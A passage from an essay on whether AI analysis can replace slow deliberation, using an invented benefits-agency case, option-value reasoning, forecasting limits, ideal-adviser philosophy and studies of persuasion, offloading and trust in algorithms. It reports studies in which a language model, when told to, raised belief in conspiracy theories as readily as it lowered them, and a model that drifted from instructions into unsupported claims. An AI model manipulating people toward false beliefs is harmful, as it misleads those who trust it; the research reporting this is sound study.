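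The shortfall comes from the forecaster's mistakes. In the 700 imaginary orders, the agency would go ahead with 500, including 50 unsound ones that would lose 150 each. It would drop 200, including 40 sound ones that would have gained 100 each. These mistakes reduce the average payoff by about 16 per order, whereas waiting reduces it by 10. With the sharper forecast, mistakes would reduce it by less than 4. AI foresight can replace waiting in a case like this when its mistakes reduce the payoff by less than waiting does.

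That is a demanding standard. The forecast of 90 or 20 per cent would have an average Brier score of 0.11, about what superforecasters score on ForecastBench, although those questions may be harder or easier than this one. The sharper forecast would need a score of about 0.03.

### Why only bad news gives a reason to wait

The economist Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, used the same reasoning to explain why companies sometimes stop investing all at once. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that a company with an irreversible project has to weigh the extra returns from starting early against what it would learn by waiting. Bernanke's 1980 working paper gives the rule. A company should go ahead at once only if

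cost of delay > chance that news will reveal a mistake × size of the mistake

For the benefits order, the cost of delay is 10, which is less than 0.3 × 150 = 45, so the head should wait. The rule gives the same upper threshold as before, since 10 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 150 only when *p* is above 0.933.

The gain of 100 does not appear in this rule, for a reason Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. If the news is good, the company collects the gain whether it started early or waited, so the gain doesn't affect the choice. Only possible bad news gives the company a reason to wait, because starting early would have been a mistake if the news is bad.

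This can lead to odd-looking advice. If the benefits order would gain 1,000 instead of 100, acting now would be worth 655, but waiting would be worth 690, so the head should still wait. A minor order with a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 150 is worth only 2, but the agency should carry it out immediately, because waiting would give up 10 to avoid an average loss of 7.5.

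The size of the gain does matter in two other ways. First, it affects whether a doubtful plan is worth keeping. With a gain of 1,000, the head should drop the order only if its chance of being sound is below 1 per cent. Second, when the gain is larger, more is often lost by waiting. If a three-week delay reduced the gain of 1,000 by a tenth, the head would lose 100 by waiting and should act at once.

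People seem to follow the principle to some extent. *Investment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which students and professional traders made investment decisions of this type and behaved broadly in line with it. But they were not reacting to an exposé about themselves. A head who is angry about one is likely to dwell on how much fraud the order might stop, even though the decision to wait depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

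### How sharp can a forecast get?

A sharp enough forecast can beat waiting, so it matters how sharp AI forecasts could become. But a forecast can be more confident without being better informed. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models obey the averaging property while they reason. Under this property, reasoning should not move a model's probability in a direction that anyone could predict from its starting point. The researchers had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model rated how confident each one seemed at each step.

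When reasoning step by step, models that initially leaned towards an answer tended to lean further towards it. This happened in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The drift at each step was small. On forecasting questions, if one answer started 10 percentage points higher than another, a single step widened the gap by about 0.4 points on average, but a long chain of reasoning has many steps. Models that drifted more also had worse Brier scores. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, there was no significant drift.

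These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave better. The mistake would be serious for the agency. If the evidence justified 85 per cent but the AI had reasoned its way up to 95, the head would act at once, which would be worth 62.5, when waiting would have been worth 75.

Even an ideal reasoner would face limits, because some systems magnify tiny differences. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and within a few simulated months the new weather looked nothing like the old. In a *chaotic* system like this, errors grow by a constant factor in each period until the forecast is useless. If they double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about twenty days. A cold spell in the sixth week would raise claimants'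 heating bills and push some of them into arrears, but an AI could know in advance only how often weeks at that time of year are cold.

Nobody has shown that most social events are chaotic in this strict sense, and the limits probably vary a great deal between questions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may involve almost no chance, so someone who understood AI and economics well enough could be nearly certain of the answer. By contrast, even a perfect forecaster could not predict some quantum events. For typical geopolitical questions, Alexander's rough estimates of how well the best possible AI could forecast, described in the section on forecasting, are far below the 93 per cent the head would need.

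Forecasting is also difficult because people can react to the forecast itself. Suppose 5 per cent of claimants would appeal if they heard no forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads another 0.5 per cent to appeal. If the agency publishes a forecast of 5 per cent, 7.5 per cent will appeal. If it publishes 10 per cent, 5 + 5 = 10 per cent will appeal, and the forecast will be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people will respond, and with a new kind of order the surest way to find out is to watch what they do.

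AI can't reliably forecast what people will do when they can work out the forecast and want to prove it wrong. Suppose an agency can check either wages or bank deposits this month, and fraudsters can disguise only one of them. If an AI predicts that they will disguise their wages, the agency will check deposits. But fraudsters who work out the prediction will disguise their deposits instead. Each side's best strategy is to choose at random, so neither can predict the other's choice better than a coin toss, even if both have better AI.

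### When waiting is a mistake

The case for waiting rests on assumptions that are often false. The agency may not learn anything useful in those three weeks. If the investigators' report could move the probability only to 80 or 60 per cent, the head would have no reason to drop the plan either way, and the agency would have spent 10 for nothing. Bernanke notes that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon should not affect the decision to invest. Waiting is also pointless if AI could work out the same thing this afternoon. If both the investigators and the AI would move the probability to 90 or 20 per cent, the head should use the AI's forecast and save the 10.

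Researchers have seldom measured how much waiting is worth in real decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, named after economists' term for the value of what a decision-maker learns by delaying, describes two studies with contrasting results. In a study of Costa Rican forests, the possibility of further learning justified extra conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth, such as how to count their benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents wanted a discount for committing immediately instead of taking another year to learn about the benefits. The discount was more than three-quarters of what they would pay in total, although the sample was small.

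Delay can also do growing harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments that wait for better science avoid wasting money they could never recover, but let warming continue that they could never reverse. Both action and delay are irreversible, so the advice to avoid irreversible steps does not settle which to choose. At the benefits agency, the cost of waiting might rise if fraudsters heard about the investigation and moved their money. As it rises, the range in which the head should wait gets narrower:

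| Cost of waiting | Drop the plan below | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 93% |
| 30 | 30% | 80% |
| 45 | 45% | 70% |
| 60 | 60% | 60% |

At a cost of 45, a head who starts at 70 per cent gains nothing by waiting, and at a cost of 60 or more, waiting is never the best choice.

The argument also assumes that nobody can reverse the action. Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and every loss is in a sense permanent. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the effects would fade on their own and how much people could undo them.

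The agency can use Bernanke's rule to work out how reversible the decision needs to be. If it could discover a mistake in three weeks and undo most of the damage, the loss might be much smaller than 150. Acting now is better than waiting if 0.3 times the loss is less than 10, which means a loss below about 33. The agency might keep the loss that low if it could restore payments and send the arrears before anyone's rent was due. After the rent date, some of the damage could not be undone.

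The old process limited the loss in a similar way because it was slow. Staff who took eleven weeks would have stopped about 27 per cent of the payments by the end of the third week. If the investigators had then found that the order was unsound, the loss would have been roughly 41 instead of 150. A deliberate three-week hold would have avoided that loss too, so the agency can get the benefit of waiting without restoring the old delay.

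Sometimes an agency learns more by acting than by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three ways a company might respond to fast-improving AI: adopting it fully, trying it out, or waiting. Waiting keeps the company's options open but, unlike a trial, teaches it nothing about how the technology would work in its own offices. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of an animal or robot that must travel to a reward to claim it. If it can see better from close up, its best choice can be to approach an uncertain reward just to learn about it, even if that reward currently seems somewhat worse than the alternative.

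The agency could write to everyone on the list and ask them to explain the mismatch, without changing their payments. Any harm from the letter would usually be far less than the harm from a stopped payment. Replies would start to arrive within days, whereas the agency would get none if it waited three weeks without writing.

### Finding out what is worth waiting for

AI can help the head choose what to wait for by listing the observations the agency could make, estimating how far each might move the probability, and working out whether that would change the decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes several systems that do something like this for AI agents with unclear instructions. One ranks the questions an agent could ask by how much a perfect answer to each would be worth, and another treats choosing a question like designing an experiment.

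An AI might give the head of the agency a table like this one, again with invented numbers. The last column assumes the head makes a final decision as soon as the observation arrives.

| What the head waits for | Cost | Chance the order is sound, afterwards | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70% | 25 |
| The newspaper's follow-up story | 5 | 75% or 65% | 20 |
| Employers' answers about 200 claimants | 2 | 95% or 5% | 61 |
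| The investigators' full check | 10 | 100% or 0% | 60 |

The follow-up story would not change the decision, though it might be what the head most wants to read. The employers' answers are slightly better than the full check, because they are nearly as informative and take two or three days instead of three weeks. A random sample of 200 is enough to estimate the share of harmless mismatches to within about 7 percentage points, and the head only needs to know whether most mismatches are harmless.

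The employers already know why they paid these people what they did, so AI can speed up the gathering of this kind of evidence. Agents could write to all 200 employers in minutes, read replies in any format, phone those who had not answered and compare the explanations with the payroll records. They would still have to wait for somebody in each payroll office to look up the answer.

The estimates in the third column are forecasts too, and an AI that is too sure of its first impression will underestimate how much it could learn. The agency could check these estimates against earlier cases by looking at how often employers' answers had overturned a suspicion of fraud. The head could then order the agents to stop the payments on Thursday unless the employers' answers show that most of the mismatches are harmless.

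## Changing one's own mind by reflection

By Thursday, the employers might confirm that most of the mismatches are fraud. The head of the benefits agency could still decide, without learning anything more, that an agency should never cut off a family's income before asking the family to explain. People often reach conclusions like this slowly, while busy with something else, and the eleven weeks left plenty of time for that.

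If reflection matters only because it leads to a better conclusion, a machine could supply that conclusion on the first morning and nothing would be lost. But reflection may also matter for what it does to the person who reflects, and the machine's conclusion would not replace that. The best test is a case in which the machine gets the conclusion right. Suppose an AI knows the head well enough to predict what they would think of the order after a month's reflection. An hour after the head signs it, the AI tells them that in a month they will regret it.

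Nobody has built such a model, and today's digital twins are far from it, since they are poor at telling people apart on new questions. But philosophers have argued about a similar idea since the nineteenth century.

### Ideal advisers

People sometimes want things that are bad for them because they don't know the facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by the user crazy88, gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed, perfectly rational version of them would *advise* them to do. These *ideal adviser* theories use the informed version's advice rather than what it would want for itself, because a fully informed person would, for example, have no wish to look up when a film starts. The post traces the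 theories back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, with later versions from John Rawls and Peter Railton.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to the question of what goal to give a superintelligent AI. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and mistakenly asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree.

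Yudkowsky also classifies such predictions by their distance from the person as they are now. The person would readily agree with a short-distance prediction once someone explained it, would need a long education before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. The head's regret after a month is probably at a short distance, or a little beyond.

Ideal adviser theories try to define what is good for a person, so a single case with no clear answer is a serious problem for them. Yudkowsky's proposal is a method for finding out what people value, and crazy88 points out that a method can be useful without being perfect. The message to the head is also such a method, so it only needs to be right often enough.

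The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone should trust what an improved version of a person would want over what the person actually wants. People replace a watch's batteries because there is a correct time, independent of what the watch shows. If nothing is good apart from what people want, there seems to be no correct answer that better-informed wants could approach. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who wants to know which ice cream they like best should first clear the taste of toothpaste from their mouth, even though their own liking settles the matter. A month might likewise give the head a clearer idea of what it is like for a family to lose its income, however the head then judges it.

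### A different month, a different conclusion

Sobel had earlier been one of the main critics of these theories, calling the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). One of Sobel's objections, which crazy88 calls "too many voices", is that people's outlook keeps changing, so each person has many ideal advisers, one for each moment, and they may disagree. The head might regret the order after a month and be proud of it after a year.

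The same experiences can also lead to different conclusions depending on which comes first. Suppose the head's support for the order runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 50. During the month, the head spends a day with the fraud investigators, which moves the head's support halfway to 100, and a day with a family whose payments have stopped, which moves it halfway to 0. If the head sees the investigators first, support rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5, so the head ends up against the order. If the head sees the family first, support falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5, so the head ends up in favour.

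An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion about a question of fact regardless of the order in which the evidence arrived. If one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of fraud by four and another divides them by three, the odds change by a factor of 4/3 in either order. But no such rule determines how much a day with a family should change what someone cares about, so it is hard to say which of the two months went wrong.

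Somebody also has to choose what the simulated month contains. The AI could simulate a head who starts out furious or one who has slept, and who spends the month with ministers, with claimants or alone. Yudkowsky thinks a prediction should include other people, because nobody becomes who they are by making decisions "alone in a padded cell". But the model's developer could change the verdict by changing whom the simulated head spends time with. If the real head chooses the conditions, the decision falls to someone who is still angry. Leaving the choice to the wiser, simulated head would be circular, because the agency would first have to decide which simulated head is wiser.

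Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, but this doesn't trouble him much as long as the results are good. A more practical reply is to simulate many months and look for what they have in common. In a post, crazy88 suggests a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which versions of the person from different times and with different histories vote and bargain. A commenter asks why voting should settle disagreements within one person when people don't accept it as the final answer to disagreements with each other.

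A vote may be unnecessary when nearly all the versions agree on something. Suppose the AI simulates 100 different months, and in 93 of them the head regrets stopping the payments without checking. In 40 of those 93, the head wishes they had written to the claimants first, in 35 that they had checked a sample, and in 18 that they had dropped the plan. The warning is then fairly solid, even though the simulations don't settle what the head should do instead. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that a distant future self's warning against something should count for much more than its instruction to do something. If the predictions vary too widely, the AI should leave the question open and consult a person, which for the agency would mean holding the order.

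If the head withdraws an order because of the model's prediction, nobody can check whether the prediction was right. To measure the model's accuracy, the agency would have to record some predictions without showing them to the head, and let the head think about those orders for a full month. It would therefore need results from real months of reflection to test whether the model could replace them.

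### "You will regret this", but why?

Another objection applies even if every simulated month leads to the same conclusion. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for a person must connect with what they care about, and that a fully informed adviser may care about different things. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gave the example that someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could exist, because anyone able to fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference would be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

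In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to the related worry that these theories reduce a person to their current motives and so cannot guide someone who wants to become different. Beaulieu would count people's ideals among their motives. If the head already wants to be a fairer official, they have some reason to consider the verdict a fairer version of them would reach.

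Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments are aimed at advisers who know everything about a person's options. They do not obviously apply to an adviser who knows only what that person is capable of knowing. Rosati's objection also gets stronger the more the imagined adviser differs from the person being advised. It is fairly weak in the agency's case, because in a month's time the head will have the same job, the same friends and mostly the same values.

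A more ordinary weakness of the message is that it gives no reason. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that someone who knows what probability they will give to a claim in the future should give it that probability now. The averaging rule for calibrated forecasts, from the section on evidence, is closely related. By this principle, a head who knew they would later think the order unjust should think so now. But in 1991 David Christensen gave a counterexample in which someone knows they are about to take a drug that will convince them they can fly. They should not believe it now just because they will believe it in an hour. A commenter on the LessWrong post, apparently Yudkowsky, makes the same point about heroin. An addicted version of him would badly want heroin, and he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any.

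A predicted change of mind should persuade the head only if it would happen for good reasons. The head might regret the order because they had seen that it was unfair, or because three weeks of hostile headlines had worn them down. "In a month you will regret this" could be true in either case, so the head has to ask why. If the AI answers that one calendar month can contain two pay packets, or that the families had no chance to explain, the head can judge those reasons directly, and the prediction has mostly served to get their attention.

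Some philosophers think that reasons also matter after the decision. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts a moral conclusion on another person's word may know that it is true without understanding why. Understanding includes being able to explain the conclusion and apply it to new cases. Suppose a minister later asks the agency to suspend rent support for anyone who misses an appointment. A head who had worked out what was wrong with the first order would probably notice the same fault in this one, while a head who had only received the warning might sign it.

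Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral advice, and people often ask a sensible friend what to do because they know their own judgement is biased. The head could also consult the AI again about the minister's request with almost no effort. This reply seems right for a single order, since the claimants are better off if the head backs down without knowing why than if the head goes ahead. It is weaker when the head has to explain the policy to a parliamentary committee, adapt it when something changes, or notice that the AI has made a mistake.

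### Minds that changed in minutes

An AI that gives reasons may not need to predict the head's future conclusion if it can change the head's mind now. The best-known evidence is from 2024. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the 20 per cent fall in belief, lasting at least two months, that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations averaged about eight minutes. Afterwards, people were also less confident in conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

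The paper has since needed a correction. According to Phelan, who summarised the notice for *Science*'s publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in the code for merging data had added stray rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern and the researchers say their findings held up in a reanalysis. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Their revised summary still gives a reduction of about 20 per cent.

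Later studies also make it unlikely that the effect was an accident of one dataset. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested conversations with 789 Americans within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when there was little established evidence to cite. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to antisemitic theories, and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) extended it to false claims about stolen elections. Members of the original team worked on both of these last two studies, so they are not fully independent replications.

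Conway (2025) reports a less encouraging result in a master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*. The model drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so it was hard to win participants' trust. Conway recommends testing several sessions that address people's moral views and identity before expecting much change.

The conversations seem to work by giving people facts. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect survived most changes but depended largely on the model being free to use evidence. The apparent source of the facts mattered less. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the effect was similar whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

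This is good news for an agency head whose order rests on a factual mistake. But the participants may not have been reflecting, because a fast change of mind can just as easily be for the worse. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a theory that people were unsure about. The model raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated the version that misled them more favourably. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to mislead. The agency head would therefore have to trust whoever wrote the AI's instructions, which a month of thinking alone would not require.

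People can also change their minds within days by talking to one another. About a fifth of the South Korean panel on the two nuclear reactors made up their minds during its three days of discussion. In the panel's own surveys, about 36 per cent were undecided at the start, 25 per cent when the three days began, and 3 per cent at the end. The earlier percentages don't show this change because they left out undecided people, and the balance between the two sides stayed almost the same.

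A US deliberative poll in 2019 had longer-lasting effects. James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. About a year later, the participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and whether they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to participants becoming more interested in politics by taking part. Sending people a summary of the weekend's conclusions would probably not have had the same effect.

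These results suggest that the head could reconsider the order in a few days, or even an afternoon, so most of the eleven weeks may have added little. But there is some evidence that waiting helps. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions with numerical answers, then asked them again either at once or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made after three weeks helped about a third as much. People who have waited are less tied to their first answer. On questions of fact, however, asking another person helped more than waiting three weeks, and an AI whose errors differ from the head's could help as much as another person and answer at once.

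### What people keep when AI does the thinking

Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for handing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or an AI. It saves effort, but people may learn less from work they did not do themselves. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). In maths practice sessions, some students used an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, which would give them the answer. Others used a tutor version with teacher-written hints and instructions not to give the answer away. All the students then took an exam without AI.

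| | Score in practice, compared with no AI | Score in the exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. An agency head who has read an excellent AI report could misjudge their own understanding in the same way.

Adults at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those who could not. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain ideas tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but the developers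 chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with.

The experiments Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published in 2025 are closer to the head's position, because participants had to form a view and pass it on. People learned about a practical subject, such as how to start a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who read the summary wrote shorter and less original advice, even when both groups had seen the same facts. Other people were also less likely to want to follow that advice. People seem to have learned something by gathering the points and fitting them together that they did not learn from reading the finished summary.

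In a smaller study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked people to quote from an essay they had just written. Fifteen of the 18 who had used ChatGPT had difficulty, compared with 2 of the 18 who had written without any tools. With so few people, this is weak evidence on its own, but it supports the same conclusion.

People remember little from AI help, yet conversations with AI changed beliefs for two months. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Someone can stay less convinced of a conspiracy theory without being able to repeat the argument that changed their mind. The participants in the conspiracy experiments had also done part of the work themselves, since they wrote out their reasons before the AI answered. The head could therefore come to believe the order was wrong, and still believe it in June, without being able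 to explain why.

None of these studies involved a senior official, and most people do not need to learn from every decision. An official who signs 1,000 orders a year might reasonably leave 950 of them to an AI's judgement and spend the time saved on the other 50. But better models may not solve the problem, because the loss comes from how little the person does, and an AI that is nearly always right gives its user even less reason to think.

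### The workshop and its report

Organisations have the same choice when they plan. A reader of Forethought's newsletter who has worked in strategic foresight objected to its idea of "scenario planning on tap". The written results of scenario planning can be useful if people read them, but the reader thinks the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while.

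The reader expects three losses if AI takes over foresight work. Decision-makers may get worse at imagining different futures, and future generations may come to feel less real to them. The range of options may also shrink, because people who know things that nobody has written down would no longer be involved. Senior British civil servants get a fair amount of training in foresight methods, which the reader thinks probably improves their everyday decisions too. That training would look like a waste of money if a machine produced the scenarios. The reader considers none of these problems fatal.

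In its reply, Forethought largely accepts the point. Tools should help organisations run many more of these exercises, rather than turn scenarios into a product people order. The university's staff learned from the graduation simulation in this way, by watching and challenging it. At the benefits agency, AI could prepare five scenarios by ten o'clock, and the head, two caseworkers and someone from the call centre could spend the afternoon on them, so a workshop that once took weeks to organise would take a day.

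The reader agreed with the aim but wondered whether an organisation short of time and money would use such a tool to hold more workshops, or would hold none and spend the time on something else. The second seems more likely at an agency that has just cut eleven weeks of work to eight hours.

### Questions instead of answers

Forethought has also sketched *reflection scaffolding*, a tool for individuals that would leave the thinking to them. The user talks through a difficult decision while the AI does most of its analysis out of sight. The AI then asks a question, points out something it noticed, or challenges a claim that seems wrong. Over time it builds a private picture of the user and tries to help them separate what they want from what they think they should want. It can also suggest small experiments and arrange to return to the subject later.

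It might first ask the head of the agency what the order is meant to achieve. If the head said the aim was to stop fraud, it might ask how many of the 40,000 they believe are fraudsters, and how they would explain the stop to someone who wasn't one. It could then ask which would be harder to defend in a year, three more weeks of payments to a fraudster or the eviction of an honest family. The head might reach the same conclusion the predictive model would have sent them, but they would also know the reasons for it.

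Two findings suggest that this could work. The Turkish students who got hints avoided the loss that came with ready-made answers. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found that people improved their estimates more when they assumed their first answer was wrong and thought about why before guessing again. A good question might therefore provide some of the distance that Vul and Pashler's participants got from waiting three weeks. But these studies used maths problems and questions of fact, and nobody has shown that the same holds for decisions about what is fair.

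Questions can also steer people towards a conclusion. An AI that asked only about evicted families would push the head towards withdrawing the order as surely as a memo would, and the head might not notice, because the conclusion would feel like their own. Forethought warns of tools similar to its own that manipulate people's choices. One protection would be to let the head see which questions the AI considered but didn't ask.

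Forethought suggests that developers could try simulating the version of a person that the person most endorses. This would be an ideal adviser the person could talk with. The head could ask it why it regrets the order, object to its reasons, and ask what would have changed its mind. The choice of starting conditions would still matter, but the head could question that choice too.

An agency could test whether any of this replaces a month of thought by using a set of orders that are not urgent. Half the managers would work through the questions on the first day and record a decision. A month later, all the managers would decide, including those who had already done so. If the first-day decisions matched the later ones, the questions would have helped managers reach the same conclusions sooner. The managers could then explain their decisions to a sceptical colleague, without the AI, to show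 whether they also understood their conclusions.

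## Whether a decision-maker consults the analysis and heeds it

AI foresight helps only if the head of the benefits agency asks for it, frames the question fairly, reads the answer and acts on it. Slow execution, by contrast, gave the head eleven weeks to reflect whether they wanted them or not, because staff could not open 40,000 files any faster.

Any of these four steps can fail. Nobody has measured how often they do, but if, for illustration, each succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Making one step perfect would raise that only to 51 per cent, and a more accurate AI would help only if its accuracy persuaded more people to use it.

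The steps are probably not independent, because a head who would not ask for advice is also less likely to follow it. If half of all heads got each step right 95 per cent of the time and the other half 65 per cent, the average would still be 80 per cent. But the careful heads would complete all four steps about 81 per cent of the time and the careless ones about 18 per cent, so the analysis would mostly help the careful heads, who need it least.

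Even with a delay, a caseworker who spots the double-pay error has to report it, and the head has to listen. But nobody had to request the delay, and some of what happened during it didn't depend on the head. Anger can fade by itself, and a claimant can go to court against the head's wishes.

### Asking, and asking fairly

Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from such tools may be the least likely to adopt them, and this worry seems well founded. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that smart, technical people post false claims on Twitter every day that they could correct by briefly consulting an AI, and that some of these people are building or investing in that AI. He is therefore pessimistic that AI superforecasters will quickly improve policy. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and one more expert opposing them may not change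 that.

This is probably the easiest step to fix. Forethought suggests building the tools into software that people already use and presenting them as a way to catch silly mistakes, which people may resent less than an offer to improve their judgement. The agency could set its software to analyse every order that affects more than 1,000 people, so that nobody would have to request the analysis.

Making sure the question is fair is harder. If the head asks how much money the order will save by June, an excellent forecaster will give an accurate and encouraging answer. The head need not be dishonest to ask this, since a person thinking about fraud will naturally ask about fraud. One remedy is a fixed list of questions for every order, such as who could lose their home and what the agency could do instead. Another is to let someone who did not propose the order write the questions.

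### Reading the answer and believing it

Organisations often pay for analysis that hardly anyone reads. In 2014 Doerte Doemeland and James Trevino counted downloads of the World Bank's policy reports and found that nobody had ever downloaded about 31 per cent of them, though some people may have read printed copies.

A person who reads the answer may still find a reason to reject it. Alexander did this when AI forecasters gave low odds to a US-China treaty on AI, a cause on which Alexander's own movement had spent money and energy. The reason was respectable, since AI specialists have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But Alexander admits that it looks bad to predict that other people will stubbornly distrust AI forecasters and then to reject those forecasters the first time their forecasts are unwelcome.

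Experiments have found both too little trust in algorithms and too much. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's, after letting some of them watch the algorithm perform. Those who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This is a particular problem for probability forecasts, because even a well-calibrated AI will often seem to have been wrong, and a decision-maker who has used one for a year will remember many apparent errors.

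Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. People in their experiments gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. One difference is that these participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. A senior official deciding whether to override their own order resembles these last two groups more than the typical participant.

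More recent work suggests that the two findings are compatible. Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies in 2025 and found that people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and the decision does not seem to depend on individual circumstances. The head might therefore accept an AI's estimate of how many claimants will appeal but dismiss its warning about how families will cope.

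Trusting the analysis too much can be just as harmful. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a problem on which GPT-4 tended to produce a convincing but wrong answer. Consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who worked without it. The model is old, but an agency whose AI wrongly approves an order would face the same danger.

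People are not good at telling when an AI is right and should be followed, and when it is wrong and should be overruled. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to reduce performance on tasks where the AI was better than the person. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. The agency could let its head adjust the AI's forecasts and record both the original and adjusted numbers, to see later which was closer.

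### Sunk and refloated

Even an organisation that commissions criticism may not accept it. In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week, $250 million exercise that combined computer simulation with real troops. Zenko (2015) reconstructs it in *Millennium Challenge* from interviews with most of the senior officials involved. A blue team of 350 people played the US forces of 2007. A red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Van Riper expected the blue team to attack, so he struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

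General Buck Kernan, whose command was running the exercise, told the controllers to refloat the ships. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise an invasion and were available for only 36 hours. The controllers then forbade the red team to fire on the arriving transport aircraft and made it put its air defences out in the open. Van Riper gave up his command after six days.

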